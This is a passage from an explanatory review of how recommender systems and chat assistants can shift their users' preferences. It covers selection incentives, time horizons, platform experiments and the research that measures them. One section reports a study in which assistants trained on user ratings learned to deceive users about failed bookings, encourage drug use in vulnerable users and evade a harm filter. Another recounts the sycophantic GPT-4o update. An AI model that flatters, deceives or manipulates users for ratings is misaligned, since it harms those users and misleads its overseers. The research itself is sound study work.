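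Selection works on a longer time scale than the learners do, which may explain some of the failures, but not those that occurred when the selection interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and is receiving the reward for it. For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½ and is copied over another learner, and the copy also earns ½ on its first move. After that, both are defecting after having defected on the previous step, so they earn −½, the lowest scores in the group, and selection starts replacing them with cooperators.

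To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer layer that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as the time-scale explanation predicts. To test the correlation explanation, they removed the outer layer and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which only averages the rewards each action has brought. At each step, the learner has a 10% chance of choosing at random and otherwise takes the action with the higher average.

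If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a learner mostly repeats itself, so its previous move usually matches its present one. If they always matched, defecting would average −½ and cooperating 0, so the learner would cooperate. In practice the learner can switch back and forth. After a run of cooperation, a random defection earns ½ and raises the average for defecting enough that the learner switches to it. The next defections earn −½ each, which lowers the average until the learner goes back to cooperating.

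In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the learner ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time, with almost equal averages for the two actions. Over a larger set of 30 runs, ten failed. But they started each run with one artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly, and with the previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but Q-learning was non-myopic only after a contrived start.

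### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs N learners in N separate copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses ½ in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because selection compares learners with one another, cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage. The method needs more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before selection, and the copies must not affect each other.

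In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without selection, except in small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests don't resemble a recommender, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. Any top article also makes that type of user more interested in its topic. The recommender is a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the click. For population-based training,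 they used 20 learners, selected by accuracy every ten steps, and ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without.

With selection, accuracy improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because a more accurate one might change users more just by being better at finding articles they like. Recommenders trained with selection caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy but more above it, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive.

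The simulation is designed so that users shift under any training method, and Krueger and colleagues claim only that selection can speed up or enlarge the shift. The result also required settings in which user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the site drift apart, so a prediction that works in one may be wrong in another. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and with selection it made no significant difference to the drift. A real platform would also struggle to keep the copies separate, since its users share posts with each other. Farquhar and colleagues later re-ran the simulation to test a counterfactual objective instead.

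### Long-term metrics in short-sighted systems

Companies can have an outer layer of selection without population-based training. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), one language-model agent proposes changes to a recommender, and another ranks the candidates and decides which to promote to live experiments and when to stop the unpromising ones. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a two-loop framework at Google in similar terms, with quick proxy measures in the inner loop and delayed business metrics in the outer one. An outer loop that picks configurations has less control than one that copies learned parameters, but it could still select a version that changes users if its experiments run long enough for the change to affect the metric, which takes a trial of three items in the two-state example.

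The metric can also lengthen the horizon. Around 2016, YouTube ranked videos by their predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that repeatedly retraining such a system amounts to reinforcement learning, even though the system looks myopic because it makes one prediction per candidate and shows the video with the highest. The prediction estimates the long-run value of showing an item, choosing the highest prediction improves the policy, and retraining on the new data estimates the value of the improved policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeating these steps leads to the policy that maximises the session metric.

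In the two-state example, one round of training is enough to make the model favor outrage items. Suppose a platform has shown calm and outrage items at random, and trains a model to predict total clicks over a ten-item session from the first item shown to a user in N. An outrage item gets 0.2 clicks on average and moves the user to S, where random items average 0.55, so the session total is 0.2 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.15. A calm item gets 0.5, but the user then stays longer in N, where random items average 0.35, so the session total is about 5.05. The model therefore ranks outrage items first, whereas it would have ranked calm items first if it had predicted only the next click.

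Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is best thought of as the longest horizon in its metrics. They admit that real systems are more complicated, because long-run predictions are hard to get right, conditions change, and platforms filter and reorder the results. They say no one has yet studied how much these complications reduce a system's ability to influence users.

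### What a longer horizon changes

If a designer really can control the horizon, shortening it doesn't always reduce influence. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects.

A system trained over a horizon of only 10 steps can't learn a strategy that takes 20 steps to carry out. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that takes a single step, such as recommending the first outrage item.

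The length of the horizon also determines whether influencing users increases total reward. Changing a user usually lowers reward at first, and a short horizon may end before later gains make up for the loss. The outrage feed needs more than two items to make up for it.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can leave out the later harm from influence. Clickbait is the standard example. A myopic system counts the click but not the reader's loss of trust in the feed. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

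Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes the user compared with a policy of doing nothing. Unlike Everitt and colleagues, they count side effects. By their definition, the myopic clickbait system has such an incentive, even though it gets no reward from the reader's disappointment.

Adding clickbait to the two-state example shows how hard it can be to choose a horizon. Suppose a user in N clicks on a clickbait item with probability 0.7, but then clicks on any later item with probability only 0.3. The table gives the average value per item of three strategies, calculated as the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.

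| Discount factor | Always calm | Clickbait first | Always outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

With a discount factor below 0.5, the system does best with clickbait, and above 0.5 it does best with outrage. At exactly 0.5 the three strategies tie, so no discount factor makes the calm feed the single best choice. The numbers are made up to produce a clean crossing, but Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. They note that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted.

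When the horizon has a fixed end, a system that has avoided clickbait until the last step will serve it there, because there is no later trust to lose. The effect of the horizon also need not stabilize as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

### When a long enough horizon always favours influence

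For one class of problems, they prove that sufficiently long horizons do favour influence. (The theorem is part of a formal model of changing preferences that they use mainly to ask which preferences a system should serve.) The user has two possible states, an original one and a changed one. One particular action causes the change, always succeeds and can't be undone. Write r̄(changed) for the average reward per step that some policy can earn in the long run once the user has changed, and r̄(original) for the highest long-run average that any policy can earn without ever changing the user. If

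r̄(changed) − r̄(original) > ε

for some positive number ε, then for any long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user.

This is because reaching the changed state takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step. In the two-state example, the average is 0.8 after the change and 0.5 before it, so the condition holds. In the earlier variant where users in S click on outrage only 45% of the time, the best average after the change is 0.45, so the condition fails and calm items remain the best choice at any horizon.

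The theorem holds whether the change is good or bad for the user, and even a tiny gain is enough if the horizon is long enough. But it assumes that the change is permanent. If users drifted back to N, the system would have to take the initial loss again each time it changed them, and a small advantage might never make up for it. The theorem also assumes that the system finds the optimal policy, which is harder over a longer horizon because it is harder to tell which early item caused a later click.

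### Change without an incentive

Krueger and colleagues note that hiding or removing the incentive to influence users does not forbid the influence, which can still happen incidentally. They think this is often the better arrangement, because an incentive to *preserve* people's preferences would also work against changes that come from good arguments. However, a platform that wants to avoid shifting its users' preferences can't rely on a myopic click predictor to ensure this.

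In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) analysed matrix factorisation, one of the most common designs. The system describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. It shows items with high scores more often. After each reaction, it updates the user's numbers to make its predictions more accurate, and nothing in the design rewards later engagement.

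They assumed that people drift a little towards what they already like. If an item's score is positive, the user likes it slightly more than the system predicts, and if the score is negative, slightly less. The effect fades for items on which the user already has a firm opinion. Suppose the system predicts that a user of medium sensitivity has a 62% chance of liking an item. In their model, the true chance is about 79%. By the time the system learns this and raises its prediction to 79%, the true chance is about 85%. The system is only correcting its prediction errors, but each correction moves the user further.

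Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has no stable point if the items are varied enough, and the numbers that describe the user keep growing. In simulations with artificial items and with real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking an item rose towards 1 for items the user leaned towards and fell towards 0 for the rest. The feed narrowed to the items that matched the user best at the start. They call this preference amplification.

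The proof depends heavily on the assumption about drift, which always places people's true preferences a little further out than the system's current prediction, so the prediction can never match them. Real tastes may instead wander, or people may get bored. But Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reached a related result with a different model. They studied a contextual bandit that treats users' preferences as fixed, even though those preferences are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions the bandit still learned what its users liked. It could polarise them more when it experimented less and stuck more to items that had done well.

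Short-term objectives can also push users towards content the platform never shows them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models users who find harmful content on their own, but recommendations affect how much they want it. In this model, a policy that maximises only the click rate can shift users' preferences towards harmful content.

No one is exploiting anything in these models, so changing the incentives would not fix them, and researchers have looked at the mix of items instead. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulated 100 users over 30 steps, and a small initial difference between groups grew into polarisation. Occasionally showing people items away from their current opinion weakened this process but somewhat reduced engagement. However, *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) cites a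 study in which standard ways of adding diversity were not enough to prevent polarisation, though the paper's own model, which also balances variety against personalisation, did counteract it.

Amplification may not even serve the platform. Kalimeris and colleagues ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations with users whose feeds had been more than 25% borderline nudity for a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system cut these videos' scores to a tenth, and a group of the same size kept the usual feed. The first group saw less and less borderline nudity, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment didn't measure whether users' tastes changed, but it suggests that the original feed was reducing engagement, much as a myopic system does when it recommends clickbait.

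## Evidence from deployed recommenders and chat assistants

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarise simulated users in an environment designed to make that possible. Whether real systems do something similar depends on whether platforms train them to optimise for future reward, whether feeds change their users, and whether a system changes users because doing so increases its reward.

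Company papers describe what a model is trained to optimise and which metrics a new version has to improve. Researchers need a randomised experiment to find out whether a feed changes people, because people who choose different feeds differ from the start.

A system can have a long horizon and change its users without changing them for the sake of reward. In the variant of the two-state example where sensitised users click on outrage only 45% of the time, an outrage item still changes the user, but a system that counts clicks over ten items gets the most clicks from a calm feed. If the platform showed some neutral users an outrage item by mistake, an experiment would correctly find that the feed changes people, even though the mistake lost the platform clicks.

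To show that reward drives the change, researchers need to compare the system with a second one trained where recommendations cannot alter users' later preferences, as in the definition of exploited user tampering. The two systems are trained differently only in whether they could gain by changing the user, so this must explain any difference in what they recommend. Because this comparison is impossible on a live platform, the best evidence that reward drives the change comes from simulated users.

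### What large platforms train for

YouTube was already ranking videos by expected watch time in 2016, and company papers from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways of looking beyond the current item. *RecoMind* (2025) has the most direct comparison of time horizons. It reports a live test on 40 million users of a video platform, comparing a reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy policy that counted only one step. Both policies chose from candidates retrieved by an earlier stage. With reinforcement learning, users watched 8.85% more videos, had 15.81% more long watches (at least ten seconds), and saved more videos.

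These are large gains for a mature product, and they show that the order and mix of items affect how long people keep watching. But the reward covers only a single session, and the figures do not show how the longer horizon helped. The policy may have spaced out similar videos to keep people from getting bored, or it may have put them in a mood to keep watching.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tried optimizing over longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. From July to October 2024, the company used it to raise revenue on a live-streaming feed, with more than 20 million people in the test group. In November and December, it ran the system for 20% of users of its short-video feed. Average watch time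 rose by 0.131%, and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, rose by 0.021%. Kuaishou's engineers regard a 0.02% gain in retention as highly significant at their scale.

Kuaishou's recommenders have also become generative, meaning that a model composes whole lists instead of scoring videos one at a time. In *SWIM* (2026), a generator makes about 70 lists from 60 candidate videos, and an evaluator picks the one to show. A new evaluator, trained on what happens over the session, ran for seven days on 5% of the main feed's traffic. It raised time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. The feed has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day in the app, so each person spent about 25 more seconds there per day. Across all users, that would add about 2.8 million hours a day.

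A platform can also lengthen the horizon by changing what its model predicts. Pinterest, where people save images ("pins") to look at later, trained a ranking model to predict whether a user would come back to a saved pin the same day or within a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which returning users' clicks on saved pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes another Pinterest system, which learns its rewards from the engagement that follows a recommendation. Pinterest tested it on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks and judged it by immediate actions, time spent, the number of active users, and a count of "successful sessions" that correlates with retention.

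Some very large platforms optimise beyond the next click, mostly over a session or about a week, but others may not. X's published weights apply to immediate reactions such as replies and likes, although a company can still choose such weights by their effect on a longer-term metric.

Retention, like any other long-horizon reward, is an ambiguous target because it can discourage clickbait but also encourage compulsive use. Watch time and return visits can increase without any change in users' tastes, so other evidence is needed to tell whether those tastes have changed.

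### Turning the ranking off

Most experiments on feeds are about politics, and most report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. People spent less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from sources that Meta had designated untrustworthy. The change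 did not significantly reduce users' hostility to the other party or their polarisation on issues, and it did not significantly affect their knowledge of the election or their political participation.

In another of the experiments, the researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The share of untrustworthy news fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, again without a detectable effect on polarisation.

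Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber theory more directly in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. From late September to late December 2020, they pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared treated users' political leaning. The share of content from like-minded sources fell to 36.2% in the treated group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and content from the other side rose only modestly. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation. The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

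Several factors may explain these results. People saw little about politics, with civic content making up 6.9% of the median user's feed. Attitudes are also hard to shift during a presidential campaign. People with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

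The experiments were also arguably too small for the theory they seemed to test. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of six weeks with a different ranking algorithm at under 0.03 standard deviations of affective polarisation, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 built up afresh every six weeks, it would reach 1.1 in a little over four years. The experiments don't show that effects accumulate this way, and the same analysis finds other reasons to doubt that social media drove the growth. The null results are good evidence against large, quick effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones that accumulate.

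### Turning the ranking on

Removing an algorithm reveals its effect on users only if that effect then wears off. In the two-state example, a user already in state S would stay there after the feed switched to calm items, so an experimenter comparing the user's state under the two feeds would find no difference.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid active US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. It did not need X's cooperation, because both feeds were ordinary settings in the app.

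| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing the investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching to the algorithmic feed are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching off the algorithmic feed are. Of the people who moved to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

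The content of the two feeds helps explain the direction of the shift. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm also showed far fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the seven weeks, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off showed no comparable change in whom they followed, so they kept seeing accounts they might have found through it.

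This is a plausible account of the asymmetry, and it could also explain the null results at Meta. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. On average they were older, more educated and more interested in news, and they may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics, though they acknowledge that personality might still explain some of it. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on also come from only about 1,200 people. These effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

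Deactivation studies fit this explanation fairly well, since people who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 election project, thousands of people left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

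### Changing what the ranking favours

Another kind of experiment keeps the ranked feed but changes which posts appear at the top. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that intercepted and reordered people's X feeds within a few seconds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four, which made up about a tenth of the average feed.

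*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) reports two ten-day experiments, which 1,256 people completed. Participants saw unaltered feeds for three days, followed by seven days of treatment. When the extension pushed flagged posts far down, people rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than the control group did. When it added more such posts, they rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first result), but reversing the treatment in a separate experiment also reversed the effect.

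The anger and sadness people reported inside the feed also fell or rose by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, but these effects were gone in the survey after the experiment. A mood that passes within days and an attitude measured the day after treatment are both parts of the user state, but they would affect a system with a one-week horizon very differently.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this approach to six months and three platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left them unchanged. The study tested five alternative rankings. One raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also lowered posts with insults or moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to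 both parties or to counter stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from credible sources with varied political leanings.

When pooled, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they rated their own party lower. For comparison, Stray and colleagues cite the long-run trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

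With ten main outcomes, a single result just under the usual 5% threshold would be weak evidence on its own. This one is more convincing because all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues had found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed whatever people saw on their phones, which probably made the effect smaller.

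Experiment length also matters for the company tests. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Kuaishou's seven-day test would be far too short to detect a change in users that took that long to improve the measured results, and even Pinterest's two-month test might miss it. A company that chooses systems by such tests can select for quick influence on users but has little ability to select for slow influence.

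### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

A popular worry is that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

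In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more from lists of four. A "balanced" system offered two videos that agreed with the one just watched and two that disagreed, while a "slanted" system offered three that agreed and one that disagreed. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after.

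Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists lowered the share of liberal videos chosen by 12 percentage points among conservatives and raised it by 6 points among liberals. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in the mix of videos offered is enough to explain the shift. Attitudes barely moved, with most estimates indistinguishable from zero even though the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were both in one experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and a group of moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

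The videos themselves could change moderates' views. Those who started with a liberal video ended up with different views from those who started with a conservative one, by two to three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. Tilting the later recommendations had little additional effect. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which grew more extreme, and Liu and colleagues again found no substantial polarisation. They stress that their findings do not cover months of viewing or small groups of vulnerable people.

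YouTube may not offer such sequences in practice. In the recommendations Liu and colleagues collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated what the system offers from what people seek out by using automated accounts that first copied real users' viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations. They concluded that viewing since 2019 has mostly reflected people's own preferences, and that recommendations have had, if anything, a moderating effect. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, so YouTube's picture of a user recovers fairly quickly. Bots have no tastes to change, so the method can't show whether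 a person's tastes would also recover.

### Attitudes, habits and tastes

Nearly all of these experiments measured political attitudes, but the incentive to change users depends on their tastes, particularly how readily they click on each kind of item after the feed has influenced them. Someone can become more hostile to the other party without clicking more than before, or develop a taste for angry videos without changing any opinions.

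To test whether feeds change people's tastes, an experiment would give two groups different feeds for a while, then show both groups the same items and compare their clicks. In the two-state example, people who had seen only calm items would click on the next outrage item 20% of the time, and people who had seen outrage would click 80% of the time. Clicks recorded while the feeds still differ can be misleading. Nyhan and colleagues found that when people saw fewer like-minded posts, they engaged with a larger share of those that remained. They may have come to want such posts more, or the ranking may have kept the most appealing ones.

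Gauthier and colleagues' data on followed accounts come closest to showing a lasting change in taste. But some of the change may be in the user's account rather than the user's taste, because the platform stores each follow and keeps using it to shape the feed, even if the user would not make the same choice again.

The experiments also give only weak evidence on whether changed users are worth more to a platform. On X, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and shifted opinions in the same people. But posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so engagement could have risen even if users hadn't changed. Stray and colleagues' rankings made people slightly less polarised, and time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant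 effect on engagement. If polarised users were always more profitable, time on X should have fallen as people became less polarised. However, the rankings changed the posts people saw as well as the people, and either change could have affected how long they stayed.

The effects researchers have found are small, and some appeared on X without any sign that X profited from the resulting opinions. This makes it unlikely that feeds have learned to change users dramatically for gain on the platforms and outcomes studied, but it does not rule out that a feed somewhere has learned to change its users for gain.

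### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Chat assistants raise a similar problem. Developers usually train them on judgements by paid raters, but user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are free and reflect what customers like. An assistant trained to get good ratings can do so by being useful or by influencing the users who give them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the assistant to reply more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. They then collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process until the ratings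 stopped rising.

They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like talks, a user describes a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rates the assistant well for supporting it.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this and dislikes hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, decides after hearing the assistant, and then rates it again.
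- In political conversations, the user's opinion is clear from the question, and the user likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four, often within a few rounds of training. The assistant encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, so that more users went ahead with them. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed similar behaviour.

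Only some of this behaviour involves changing the user for the sake of later reward. An assistant that applauds a user's existing wish to take drugs gets its good rating at once, in a single-reply conversation. This is closer to showing outrage to a user who is already in S. In the advice conversations, the assistant can gain later reward by changing the user, because its first message affects what the user does, which affects the next rating. Williams and colleagues arranged for the harmful action to give the user a good experience, which raised the user's rating of the assistant, and they admit that this is unrealistic. A direct test of the incentive would retrain the assistant with users whose decisions did not depend on its advice. If it stopped playing down the drawbacks, the earlier behaviour must have been a way of influencing the decision.

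The horizons were only one or two replies long. The researchers also tried training over up to ten replies, but the process was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weakness in their training method and expect better methods to make long-range manipulation more effective, though this is still a conjecture.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

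Most people probably would not reward a therapist for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions of the two groups differed in other ways.

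A simplified calculation shows why a small minority can matter. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and 2% only to encouragement. An assistant that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that always encourages pleases 2%. One that can tell the two groups apart pleases everyone. It gives up nothing with the majority, so the last two points are pure gain, and training keeps pushing towards them as long as something in the conversation reveals who is who. (Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.)

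This behaviour would not show up in averages. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Feed experiments with null results could likewise miss large effects on a few people. If a feed moved 2% of people by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out and smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues measured.

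Attempts to repair the training only partly worked. Adding standard safety data improved scores on the safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. It stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

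When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so the justifications are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, though the definitions of user tampering don't require intent.

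The researchers simulated all the users in this study and chose what would earn a good rating. They cite work with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human judgements can teach a model to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. This effect is milder than encouraging drug use, but it arose even though the model could not single out individual evaluators.

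### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, user ratings helped make ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In an account published that May, the company said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. Its automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like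 the model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

The worse model did better in both the live test and the ratings because both depended on what users liked at the time. A test that has the same weakness as the reward cannot detect the errors that weakness causes. Platforms that judge a new feed by watch time and return visits have a similar problem.

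The episode shows that ratings from real users can push a deployed assistant towards telling people what they want to hear. An agreeable answer can get a thumbs-up immediately, without first changing the user, so nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to change people to earn better ratings later. The flattery may well have changed some users anyway. If so, the model influenced them without having an incentive to, like the myopic click predictor, and it would need a longer horizon to benefit from that influence.

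## Rewarding predicted engagement from a fixed model of the user

If rewarding clicks gives a recommender system an incentive to change its users, the simplest fix is to reward something closer to what users want. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), most evaluations of recommenders still treat clicks and similar behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A platform could instead ask users whether they are satisfied.

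### Paying for satisfaction

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou does this on its video feed. Once someone has watched seven seconds of a video, or half of it, the app may ask "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, so the company collects fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A separate part of the model learns from these answers and shifts the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with, which keeps the far more plentiful clicks from outweighing the answers.

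In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both parts.

Other developers have had trouble getting users to answer surveys, or have used other signals instead. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a research news service, and finds little or no published work that follows users' experience of a recommender over time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chat assistant on heart reactions, partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as retention.

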